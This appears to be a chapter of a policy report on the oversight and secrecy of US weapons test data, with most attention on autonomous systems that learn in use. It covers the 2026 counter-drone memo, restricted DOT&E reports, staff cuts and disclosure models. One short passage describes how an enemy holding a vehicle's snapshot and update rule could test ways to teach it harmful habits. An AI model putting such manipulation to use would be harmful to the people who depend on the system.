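While researchers were calling for more frequent checks, the Pentagon moved to reduce them for counter-drone weapons. On 28 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of systems that detect or bring down hostile drones. Once a weapon has had a safety review for a given configuration and use, the armed services may not carry out another unless a material change has brought a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

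This makes sense for ordinary equipment. If the Army has established that a jammer is safe to use at an airfield, the Navy gains little from studying the same question for six months while drones fly over its bases. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports a similar but wider principle, that officials must use another service's or agency's existing approvals and test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat.

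The word "configuration" is hard to apply to a system that learns. If it means the model and the software version, two copies with very different experience have the same configuration, and a safety review of one would count for both. An official who suspected that one copy had changed would have to show a material change and a new risk before ordering the review that might reveal them. The department could avoid this by counting the learned state as part of the configuration. The public summaries of the memorandum do not mention learning.

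The bar applies to safety reviews. Legal reviews continue under a separate rule, which sets a target of 10 days from when the lawyers have the information they need. That may be enough time to review a net gun, but it would not allow for new trials of a weapon that had changed since its last test, so the lawyers would have to rely on the measurements they were given.

Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports only changes about legal staff. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's General Counsel through the counter-drone task force's lawyer, and the corrected copy omits a line about coordinating "fielding reviews" with another lawyer. Nothing in the article suggests that the rule on safety reviews changed.

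Many counter-drone weapons would also avoid the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense exempts weapons that defend a base with people on it against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects rather than people and an operator can step in. If such a weapon learns in use, the main check left after delivery would be the general retesting rule, which applies to every type of programme. The rule's effectiveness would depend on how the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation uses it, and that office has fewer staff than two years ago.

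The memorandum's provision for limited approvals could help. ExecutiveGov reports that officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The aim is to get equipment to the troops before the paperwork is complete. But the 2016 licensing scheme also called for approvals with conditions and an end date, and officials could write an approval that lapses after a set number of engagements.

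### How medicine and aviation handle it

Civil regulators have faced the same question with products that can kill people when they fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of an AI-based medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan will generally need one. The agency's 2024 guidance covers updates the software makes automatically as well as those engineers install.

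A military version would settle much of the argument over what counts as a material change, because the testers and the developer would agree on this beforehand. A plan for the vehicle could let it learn new routes and adjust to mud, require it to pass a fixed set of trials after each update, and forbid any change in what it recognises as a target. The limits on the F-15's 23 weights served a similar purpose on a small scale, though NASA's engineers still found harmful behaviour within those limits.

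Aviation regulators have been stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning deals with systems that learn during development and stay fixed in operation, and leaves online learning for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year separates "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. An airliner with a controller that learned in flight, as the F-15's did, would probably have no settled route to approval under either document.

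The medical approach looks like the better model for armed forces that are determined to use learning systems, but it would work less well for them than for hospitals. A hospital device usually stays within reach of its maker, who can test an update against stored cases with known answers before patients depend on it. A vehicle cut off by jamming may have to act on what it learned an hour ago without any such test. The FDA also approves devices it does not buy, whereas the officials who would accept a change plan for a weapon work for the department that wants to use the weapon.

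## The public record of withheld and shared test data

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who decides how the retesting rule applies to each US weapon, also reports to Congress every year on how major weapons performed in trials. In July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page still listed these reports back to 2000. On 30 July, the director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of them, although none was classified. The newest was the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), then four months old.

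The annual reports are summaries, so an outsider could never have rerun a trial from them. But they list which weapons the armed forces have tested and describe what went wrong. The older ones also provide a baseline. If a contractor announces that a drone now finds 80% of its targets, a buyer may be able to look up how an earlier version did.

The Department of Defense removed decades of weapon test reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the department issues after an FBI background check. The department said "defence partners" could still get the reports. Those losing access are mainly journalists, independent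 researchers and the general public.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the director to give Congress an annual report that is unclassified and "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The other requires the department to post its legally required reports to Congress on a public website. The second law applies more directly to a card-only website because it governs who can read the report, rather than what goes into it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross relied on the first law in a letter of 12 August to Defense Secretary Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), and asked for an explanation by 26 August. According to press reports of its statement, the department gave a security reason but cited no law.

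The removal was also incomplete. On 17 August POGO found that only the links had gone, and that anyone who knew a file's address, or found it with a search engine, could still open it on the same website. POGO has since compiled its own collection of the annual reports and of the lists of programmes that the office oversees. For the old reports, the public has therefore lost convenience more than information. Withholding the next annual report, due in early 2027, would matter more because the public would have no earlier copy to use instead.

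Officials have restricted the reports before, briefly taking them off the website after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still giving printed copies to news organisations. Warren and Norcross also cite a December 2021 news report that the office planned to restrict information on some weapons programmes.

### Fewer testers, and two months without data

The office had already lost most of its civilian staff. GAO counted its authorised civilian posts before and after Hegseth's order of May 2025:

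| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to only 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 were presumably in the two directorates that the office abolished, one of which dealt with emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The often-cited figures of 126 and 30 are numbers of posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. The office has since regained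 some posts, but few in land warfare, which would presumably cover an unmanned ground vehicle.

Press counts of the programmes that the office stopped overseeing don't agree. Breaking Defense reports that the office removed 90 programmes from a list of 173, while POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152. GAO's table shows 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025, so 173 is the number left after the cut. The staff losses did not cause all 92 removals. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. In the remaining cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those decisions it would have made with a full staff.

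Hegseth's order also cut the office off from test data, apparently unintentionally. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre behind the 2016 licensing scheme, manages the department's raw test data under contract. The order ended contractor support within seven days, and GAO found that this disrupted the office's access to the data for about two months. During those months, officials watching for changes in a learning vehicle would have had no central record to consult. The staff also lost some of their secure rooms for classified work.

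GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own data store. Its audit points to a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but identifies no weapon that has done so.

### The F-35 audit

A second dispute that summer concerned GAO's own work. On 25 June 2026 GAO completed its yearly review of F-35 fighter production and modernisation. Department of Defense officials concluded that the review contained Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for material that is not secret but is still restricted by the government, so GAO could publish only the title. It had reviewed the programme every year since 2005, and none of its acquisition reviews had received this label before, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). The four defence committees of Congress still received the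 full text.

American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* notes that the department has not said which information was sensitive. The 2025 edition gives some idea of what the public is missing. It reported that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, and that a major hardware and software upgrade was about three years behind schedule. These are facts about management rather than test measurements, but they would help an outsider judge whether the aircraft in a given trial had the equipment the buyers were promised.

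The department did not withhold everything about the F-35. In the same month, GAO published an audit of the aircraft's upkeep. It reported that the share of the time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions had fallen from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025, which looks like more useful information for an enemy. GAO's *F-35 Program*, an audit of spare parts, came out in November. A report on munitions stocks also became public that month, after a classified version in September, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*. Officials and auditors had removed the sensitive parts of that report and released the rest, but officials decided that they could release nothing from the F-35 review.

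An earlier F-35 test report was released late and only in part. The department approved full-rate production of the aircraft in March 2024. A month before, the test office had reported serious shortcomings, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead*. POGO posted a redacted copy of the report only after the decision, when it could still help people understand the decision but was too late to help them argue for a different one.

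Congress has kept better access than the public, though a new order may complicate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 President Trump instructed federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about any inquiry they receive from Congress. They must withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, and can lose their contracts if they do not comply. The White House says it is protecting executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential.

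Measurements from a weapons trial are not clearly communications of that kind, and no contractor is reported to have used the order to withhold them. But a committee that asked a manufacturer for the training records of a vehicle that learns in use would now also be dealing with the White House.

### What government testers cannot get

The Department of Defense's own testers sometimes lack data too. In its 2025 guidebook, the department warns about vendors who withhold proprietary data, which shows that experienced officials expected refusals. But the guidebook names no vendor and gives no count of cases, so readers cannot tell from it whether refusals are routine or rare.

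*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a GAO finding that Air Force officials had difficulty getting data in time on the T-7A Red Hawk, a new jet for training pilots. This was partly because the government's own cybersecurity rules made it hard to transfer large files. The data was delayed rather than refused, but late records of a system that keeps learning may describe a version that no longer exists.

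GAO's better-known findings about data rights concern repairs. In 2023, it reported that the armed services lacked technical data they needed to take over more F-35 maintenance from contractors. Gaps in the government's test data likely have a similar cause. A contract determines which records the government can demand, and a company has little reason to hand over more once it has signed.

Testers therefore need a say before the contract is signed. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the department's policies involve them in planning how it will buy each weapon. The department accepted seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

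### Which autonomous weapons have passed review

The public does not know which weapons have been through the senior review under Directive 3000.09. In March 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. Officials stopped giving such answers after the department revised the directive in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

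DefenseScoop asked several times that year whether any system had been through the process. A spokesperson replied that the department could not comment "with regard to any particular weapon system", and gave no reason. At a conference in August 2023, one official said that reviews had started but that he or she could not say much more because the matter was "not unclassified". DefenseScoop also asked whether silence was official policy and did not get an answer, so the department appears to have relied on practice and not on a published rule.

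The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the reports arrive on time, they will give some elected members information that the public cannot get. The department has been slow to answer a similar request. Congress gave the test office 60 days after the 2026 appropriations act to explain how the staff cuts had affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had not done so.

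Secrecy about the reviews, unlike secrecy about results, prevents outsiders from telling whether a weapon was approved, was exempt, or received a waiver for urgent military need. If they knew that a weapon had passed, they could at least ask what evidence the reviewers saw and whether the weapon had changed since.

### Ukraine, the allies and other states

Ukraine has shared some of its military data far more widely, even during the war. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video feeds from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In 2026 Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, opened a "Dataroom" where approved developers can train AI models on recordings from the war, at first mainly to detect and intercept attacking drones. The defence ministry has also begun to give allies controlled access to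 battlefield data for the same purpose. The government sets the conditions for using the data and does not make the recordings public.

Ukraine's sharing of military recordings is the clearest evidence that a state can let outsiders use sensitive military data without publishing them, but it is weaker evidence that a state can do the same with test results. The recordings show mostly Russian equipment and tactics, so sharing them reveals less about the weaknesses of Ukraine's own weapons than an American test report might reveal about an American weapon. They are also training data, so a buyer can use them to judge a finished drone only if somebody holds some back for testing.

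Allies have gone further by sharing AI models in at least one trial of learning systems. In April 2023 Britain, Australia and the United States used a group of drones to detect and track military vehicles at Upavon in southern England. The British Ministry of Defence announced that the three countries had exchanged models and retrained some of them during flight. A country that receives a model can test the same learned state on its own equipment. The announcement did not include how often the drones were right.

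When a document is restricted, even a close ally can have about as little access to it as the public. Britain flies the F-35 and helped to develop it, yet its defence ministry "has not had sight of" GAO's 2026 review. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) quotes this from a minister's written answer in September. The answer does not mean that the United States refused a request, and Britain may well get similar information through its own role in the programme.

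Other governments have also classified reports they used to publish. In 2019 the German defence ministry classified its regular report on the readiness of the armed forces' main equipment. Eberhard Zorn, Germany's most senior officer, argued that the report had become so detailed that outsiders could draw conclusions about the forces' current abilities. Members of parliament could still read it in a secure room. The report covered readiness, not test results, but the Pentagon gave a similar reason seven years later, that harmless details can become harmful when combined.

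Most of the documented cases are American, probably because the United States publishes more. Its test office and auditors have reported on named weapons for decades, and the law requires much of this reporting, so people notice when a report is missing. China and Russia do not publish a comparable series of test reports, so the lack of reported disputes there is not evidence of openness.

### Secrecy that leaves no trace

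The record has a similar bias within the United States. Nearly all of these cases concern conventional aircraft or whole collections of reports, and none documents a refusal to hand over the snapshot or experience log of a weapon that learns in use. Few such weapons may exist, testers may have received what they asked for, or nobody may have thought to ask. Refusals may also have taken place and been kept secret. The public record is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

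Some data never reach the offices that might publish them. The armed services can buy equipment through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the test office's oversight list, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million two years earlier to watch more of them. Staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. If a learning drone was bought this way without the office's oversight, the annual reports might never have mentioned it, and taking them offline would not change what outsiders knew about it.

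Even when an official evaluation exists, the public may learn almost nothing about it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) is listed on a public website with a date and a number. According to its title, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the evaluation in a classified annex to a defence act. According to the entry, the report is classified and no redacted version is available. The entry does not identify what the inspectors examined, or whether it was a weapon. A contractor's snapshot of a learning vehicle would probably leave even less trace, since companies do not publish lists of the files they keep.

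## Arguments for and against keeping test data secret

Officials are sometimes right to withhold test data. An army that published a full account of where its unmanned vehicle gets lost would help its enemies choose where to fight. But secrecy can also protect a poor product or an official's career, and outsiders usually can't tell why the data was withheld.

### What an enemy could learn

Suppose a vehicle completes 196 of 200 test runs in clear weather and 62 of 100 in fog. Its overall success rate of 86% is of little use to an enemy. From the separate figures, an enemy could learn that the vehicle fails 38% of the time in fog and wait for those conditions. The vehicle's commander needs the same figures to know when to keep it at base.

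Governments treat leaks of this kind as serious crimes. In June 2024 a grand jury indicted an Air Force veteran on charges of leaking secrets about the vulnerabilities of American weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Special Access Programs*.

Even a list of test sites can be sensitive. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers who keep adjusting a system to one setting can fit it too closely to that setting. In the paper's hypothetical example, a weapon trained on many climates but validated only in temperate parts of Europe might do badly in the tropics. An enemy could use the list of test sites to guess where the weapon is weak, and a buyer could use it to see which conditions nobody has tested.

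An enemy can also discover the vehicle's weaknesses by fighting it. If the enemy can see when the vehicle fails, they have an 80% chance of seeing at least three failures in ten encounters in fog. In clear weather, the chance of three failures in ten encounters is less than one in a thousand. Secrecy would therefore protect the weakness in fog only until the enemy had seen the vehicle in fog a few times. A failure that happens once in 500 runs stays hidden from the enemy for much longer, but it also stays hidden from the soldiers who depend on the vehicle.

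Facts that are harmless alone can also become harmful in combination, an idea lawyers call the mosaic theory. One report might mention that a vehicle's camera struggles with low sun, another that supply convoys leave at dawn, and a third that the road runs east. Together they suggest when to attack. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the theory uncontroversial as a description but notes that governments usually offer it as an argument. American courts have accepted that an item may look trivial to an outsider but matter greatly to someone with a broader view (emptywheel, *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*).

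The problem with the mosaic theory is that almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that agencies were increasingly using the theory to refuse information requests, which he found disturbing. The theory has more force now than it did then because, as the Pentagon points out, AI makes scattered facts easier to combine. It would be even more convincing if officials had to name the combination they feared, in private to a judge or committee if necessary.

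A reader could work out from an experience log alone where the army operates, how its vehicles move together and how far their sensors reach. To show how a vehicle learned, the log has to record what the vehicle's sensors detected, what the vehicle did and what happened next, usually with times and positions.

A snapshot is more dangerous if the enemy also has the update rule. The enemy could then run a copy of the vehicle on a computer and test thousands of ways to teach it a bad habit, such as avoiding a safe road, before trying the best one in the field. Stolen software from a system that does not learn would also let an enemy search for weaknesses, but not for ways to teach it bad habits. The danger is limited because vehicles with different experience may not respond to the same trick.

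### Trade secrets, embarrassment and habit

Companies have their own reasons to keep data private. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, the former NATO and IBM official E.J. Herold described a tension between firms' wish for profit and governments' wish for secrecy, but he found that most firms guarded their clients' secrets as carefully as military personnel did. He was discussing how to keep secrets from enemies and did not address firms giving their own files to government testers.

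The trade-secret argument is strong for source code, training data and learned weights, which a rival could copy, but weak for test scores. Knowing that a vehicle fails in fog would not enable a rival to build one, although it might deter customers. Learning in use weakens the firm's claim further, because after a year in service some of the vehicle's learned behavior comes from the army's missions rather than the firm's engineers.

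President Reagan's 1982 order on classification banned officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, reads the ban as a short guide to how people abuse secrecy, and points out that it works only if enforced. Enforcement is hard when a report is both embarrassing and sensitive, as a report on a weapon that fails in fog would be.

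Much secrecy probably has no deliberate motive. An official may lose a career for releasing a harmful document but will seldom face consequences for withholding a harmless one. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, adds that classification is hard to challenge partly because "damage to national security" has no precise definition.

The Pentagon now makes part of this criticism itself. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and trap vital data. ExecutiveGov also reports an Air Force notice from August that described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. These admissions are credible because they come from the people who run the system, but they don't estimate how many documents are wrongly classified or address test data specifically.

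Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classification, with a limited version due within 180 days, by early April 2027. His stated aim is to help the department work faster, not to inform the public. Earlier reforms have been slow to change habits. A policy signed in late 2023 was meant to put fewer space programmes under the tightest access rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*. Nearly a year later, classification still hampered the Space Force, according to *Despite New Policy, Space Force Remains Stymied by Classification* (Hadley, 2024).

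### How quickly a secret goes out of date

If a vehicle loses a fifth of its remaining known weaknesses each month as it learns, only 7% will be left after a year. An old list of those weaknesses would be of little use to an enemy, although the vehicle may have picked up new ones. The calculation doesn't apply to weaknesses in the vehicle's camera, because learning cannot replace hardware.

| Information | Fixed system | System that learns in use |
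|---|---|---|
| Camera fails in fog | Sensitive until someone replaces the camera | Much the same, though the vehicle may learn to slow down |
| Vehicle avoids brown ground | Sensitive until the next software update | May change within weeks |
| Places and tactics in the logs | Sensitive while the army still uses them | The same, but a checker needs more of the logs |
| How experience changes behaviour | Does not arise | Sensitive for as long as the update rule stays in use |

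When a vehicle learns in use, there is therefore more reason to keep its logs and update rules secret, but less reason to keep old test results secret. An official who withholds a two-year-old result because it reveals the vehicle's present weaknesses cannot consistently dismiss the same result as out of date when a critic cites it. Part of the result may still be current, but then the official should be able to say which part.

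Test results become safer to release as they become less relevant to the vehicle in service, which makes them less useful to outsiders. Old results would still let outsiders check whether the developer's original claim was true and whether the test could have detected the faults that appeared later.

### The conflict in arms control

Diplomats negotiating arms control have faced a similar problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection must reveal enough to prove a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage, and that sometimes no inspection can do both.

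Their model makes the first requirement exact. If we ignore the discount it applies to future gains, a state has no reason to arm in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for keeping the deal, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if caught, and k is the cost of the effort. With the invented values S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, τ must be at least 33% if λ is 10%, and at least 88% if λ is 20%.

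The second requirement limits how high the chance of detection can be. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

Iraq is the clearest of their examples. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but the office that had hidden them also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other. The CIA had also placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had something to hide.

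The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how the conflict between secrecy and verification can ease. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed a sensor at one factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military power.

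Other scholars doubt that inspection is the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts willingness to make a deal before the problem of enforcing it. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that China and Russia do not want the stability the United States seeks. The missile treaty does not settle the dispute, because the inspection plan and the Soviet leadership both changed before it was signed.

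The people who check test data are usually less hostile than an enemy, so a country can show its own auditors more, provided that they keep the data safe. But a vehicle that learns in use poses a problem similar to Iraq's, because the log that explains a failure may also reveal where the army was operating.

### Revealing a strength and hiding a weakness

Secrecy also has a military drawback, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. But some weapons stop working once the enemy knows how to counter them. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the enemy would struggle to respond.

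Their main example is the American ability to track Soviet submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had few other ways to get warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to counter it if they found out. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained much of the ability and spoke about it openly, because the Soviets could not easily build quieter submarines.

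The owner of a weapon has to respond when test data reveal a fault in it. If engineers can correct the fault in a week, the data need to stay secret only until the corrected version has passed its tests. The case for secrecy is much stronger if the fault is in a sensor that will take five years to replace. Quick retraining should therefore shorten the time some data are kept secret, although the retrained version may have new faults.

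An army can sometimes keep only part of its test data secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests revealing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. For instance, an army could publish the 86% success rate but withhold the figures for fog. Holmes also warns that soldiers who never get to practise with a very secret weapon will use it badly.

In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate an opposing risk, that technology may spread. According to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), revealing a new weapon during a crisis could achieve nothing or make matters worse unless the United States first reformed its planning.

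Partial disclosure can also be used to deceive. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how they worked, and it recommends that officials consider such deception. But if a government may mislead enemies about its weapons, buyers and allies have less reason to believe published scores that they can't check.

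### What silence reveals

A simple model shows when it is reasonable to assume that anyone who hides a test result has a bad one. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe real weapons.

Suppose the quality of different developers' vehicles is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own vehicle's quality and can prove it by publishing test data, but publishing causes a loss of c, which includes any harm to security or trade secrets. Observers value a silent developer's vehicle at the average quality of all the silent developers' vehicles. If every developer whose vehicle's quality is below a cut-off t stays silent, that average is t/2. A developer at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

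If publishing costs 0.2, the process might run as follows. At first everyone is silent and observers assume a quality of 0.5, so only developers with a quality above 0.7 gain by publishing. Once they have published, the average quality of the rest falls to 0.35, and developers above 0.55 now gain by publishing too. The cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 0.4.

| Cost of disclosure | Share who stay silent | Average quality of the silent |
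|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0.5 |

When the cost of disclosure is low, only developers of poor vehicles withhold their test data, so observers are right to be suspicious. At a cost of 0.5, every developer stays silent and observers learn nothing from the silence. Blanket secrecy has the same effect, so the removal of 25 years of test reports in 2026 is not evidence against any particular weapon in them. Blanket secrecy also hurts good developers, since observers would value a vehicle of quality 0.9 at only 0.5.

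American officials judged Iraq's silence as if disclosure were cheap, when for Saddam it could have been fatal.

Silence is also hard to interpret if some developers have no data. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to the economist Dye. In the same model, suppose publishing is free but a quarter of developers never ran the test. Those who ran it now stay silent if their quality is below one third. Half of all developers are then silent, and half of the silent developers have no results to withhold.

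The same paper applies the theory to the age of information. Holders of fresh observations pay to certify them, and holders of sufficiently old ones stay silent. This pattern would fit learning vehicles well, because a firm that tested its vehicle last week has good reason to prove it, while a firm with a two-year-old test gains little by proving that the test is not three years old. A missing date on a test report may therefore be a warning sign.

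Other models give different answers, so buyers should not treat the percentages in the table as forecasts. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure is possible if the cost never exceeds the value of what the owner would reveal. That condition is unlikely to hold for weapons, because a report on a poor weapon has more weaknesses to list. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), observers interpret information imperfectly, and everyone may disclose despite a small cost. At higher costs, one possible outcome is that disclosure increases as the cost rises.

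### The case for openness

Kantrowitz, who once chaired a research laboratory, argues that open projects correct their mistakes sooner than secret ones. Anyone can correct an ordinary error, but powerful people defend a "cherished" error because their money or reputation depends on it. Outside scientists can attack such an error with evidence if the project is open, but in a secret project the dispute tends to become a political fight that the more powerful side wins.

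This is plausible, but Kantrowitz offers few examples. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic review, makes the same criticism and notes that private companies often develop good products in secret. A commenter on the review adds that the Manhattan Project succeeded in secret and that long-established secret agencies show no obvious decline. Kantrowitz had allowed for short wartime successes, so the open question is whether the harm from secrecy grows over time or stays roughly constant.

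He proposed that governments fund open research alongside secret projects, without access to their data, which avoids part of the dispute. Open work on codes had already shown how a small group of outsiders could find weaknesses that a secret agency might miss. Researchers could likewise study how civilian vehicles lose old skills, and warn military testers about a type of fault without revealing where any military vehicle has it.

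Safety is a more direct argument against secrecy. According to The Straits Times, Senator Warren told Bloomberg News that hiding reports of weapon malfunctions could lead to soldiers' deaths. This is a reason to give soldiers the data, but not necessarily to publish it. But secrecy also keeps information from people inside the armed forces. Green and Long report that players in some classified war games know so little about secret weapons that one organiser called the weapons "magic pixie dust". Civilians near a weapon have even less access to information about it, although it may mistake them for targets.

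Legislatures need test data to decide whether a weapon is worth its price. Their members can read some of it in private, but they then cannot discuss it with most outside experts or fully explain their votes. The Pentagon has also classified its plan for spending $150 billion, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *DOD's decision to classify budget reconciliation spending plan draws concerns*. Such secrecy can later reduce public trust in government. The US Atomic Energy Commission probably lost much of the public's trust through unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

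Allies have practical reasons to want the data. Long explains in the podcast that planning a joint operation is difficult when some participating countries cannot know what a weapon does. The physicist Edward Teller claimed more broadly that openness would strengthen America's alliances (Teller 1987, in *Secrecy in Science*).

Openness can also damage an alliance by exposing an ally's weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because they would have shown France how few weapons Britain had. Coe and Vaynman quote a warning in a British cabinet committee's 1933 record that inspections would reveal Britain's promise to defend France as "of no use at all". Secrecy preserved France's confidence in the promise, but left France relying on help that Britain might not have been able to give.

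## What an outside checker would need to be given

How much an army would have to reveal depends on what the checker wants to establish. Suppose a drone patrols the edge of an airbase, looking for intruders. It learned throughout 200 test runs, and its developer claims that it failed in under 5% of them. A run counts as a failure if the drone misses an intruder, raises a false alarm or leaves its permitted area. The test report lists 8 failures, or 4%.

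The claim is true of those 200 runs if the drone failed fewer than ten times. A buyer will probably take it to describe the drone on sale, which is much harder to support. Even if the drone had been frozen throughout, 8 failures in 200 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The developer could have ruled out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence only if the drone had failed at most four times. Because the drone was learning, each of the 200 runs tested a different version, as in the earlier calculation for 300 runs.

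The order of the failures matters too, because the report would give a 4% failure rate whether all eight came in the first 50 runs or the last 50. In the first case, the drone may have learned to avoid them, but in the second, it was failing in 16% of runs by the end.

### Rerunning a single run

A checker needs seven kinds of record to repeat the drone's 57th run from the same learned state, with the same inputs in the same order and the same method of counting failures.

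| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot from before the run | The checker starts with a drone that has learned something else, and cannot tell a false report from a different history |
| Experience log, with the raw sensor data | The checker cannot give the drone the same inputs or see what it learned from |
| Update rule and its settings | The rerun goes wrong as soon as the drone learns something |
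| Random seeds | The drone explores differently and may learn a different habit |
| Hardware and software versions | An unnoticed difference in the code changes the result |
| Test conditions | The checker cannot tell whether the intruders were easy to see |
| Scoring rule | Two honest people count different numbers of failures |

The starting state can matter even for a machine that doesn't learn. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes an American air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia whose timing error grew the longer it stayed switched on. On 25 February 1991 it had been running for over 100 hours, and its search for an incoming Scud missile was off by nearly 700 metres. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. A test soon after switching on would have missed the fault, so a useful test record had to include the running time.

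The best-documented attempt to check a claim about military software followed a missile-defence test in June 1997. A sensor observed a mock warhead and nine decoys in space. The contractor TRW later analysed the data and reported that its software had picked out the warhead. A former TRW engineer alleged fraud, and two groups examined the software. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) concluded that neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim.

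One group was Nichols Research, a contractor that already worked for the programme office. It obtained the source code, repeated 13 of TRW's simulated cases and added 35 of its own. The software met its requirements in 45 of the 48, but all the cases involved simple threats, and the software received perfect information in advance about what each object would look like. Nichols never ran the actual flight data. Its engineers told GAO that doing so would have taken two weeks once they had everything they needed.

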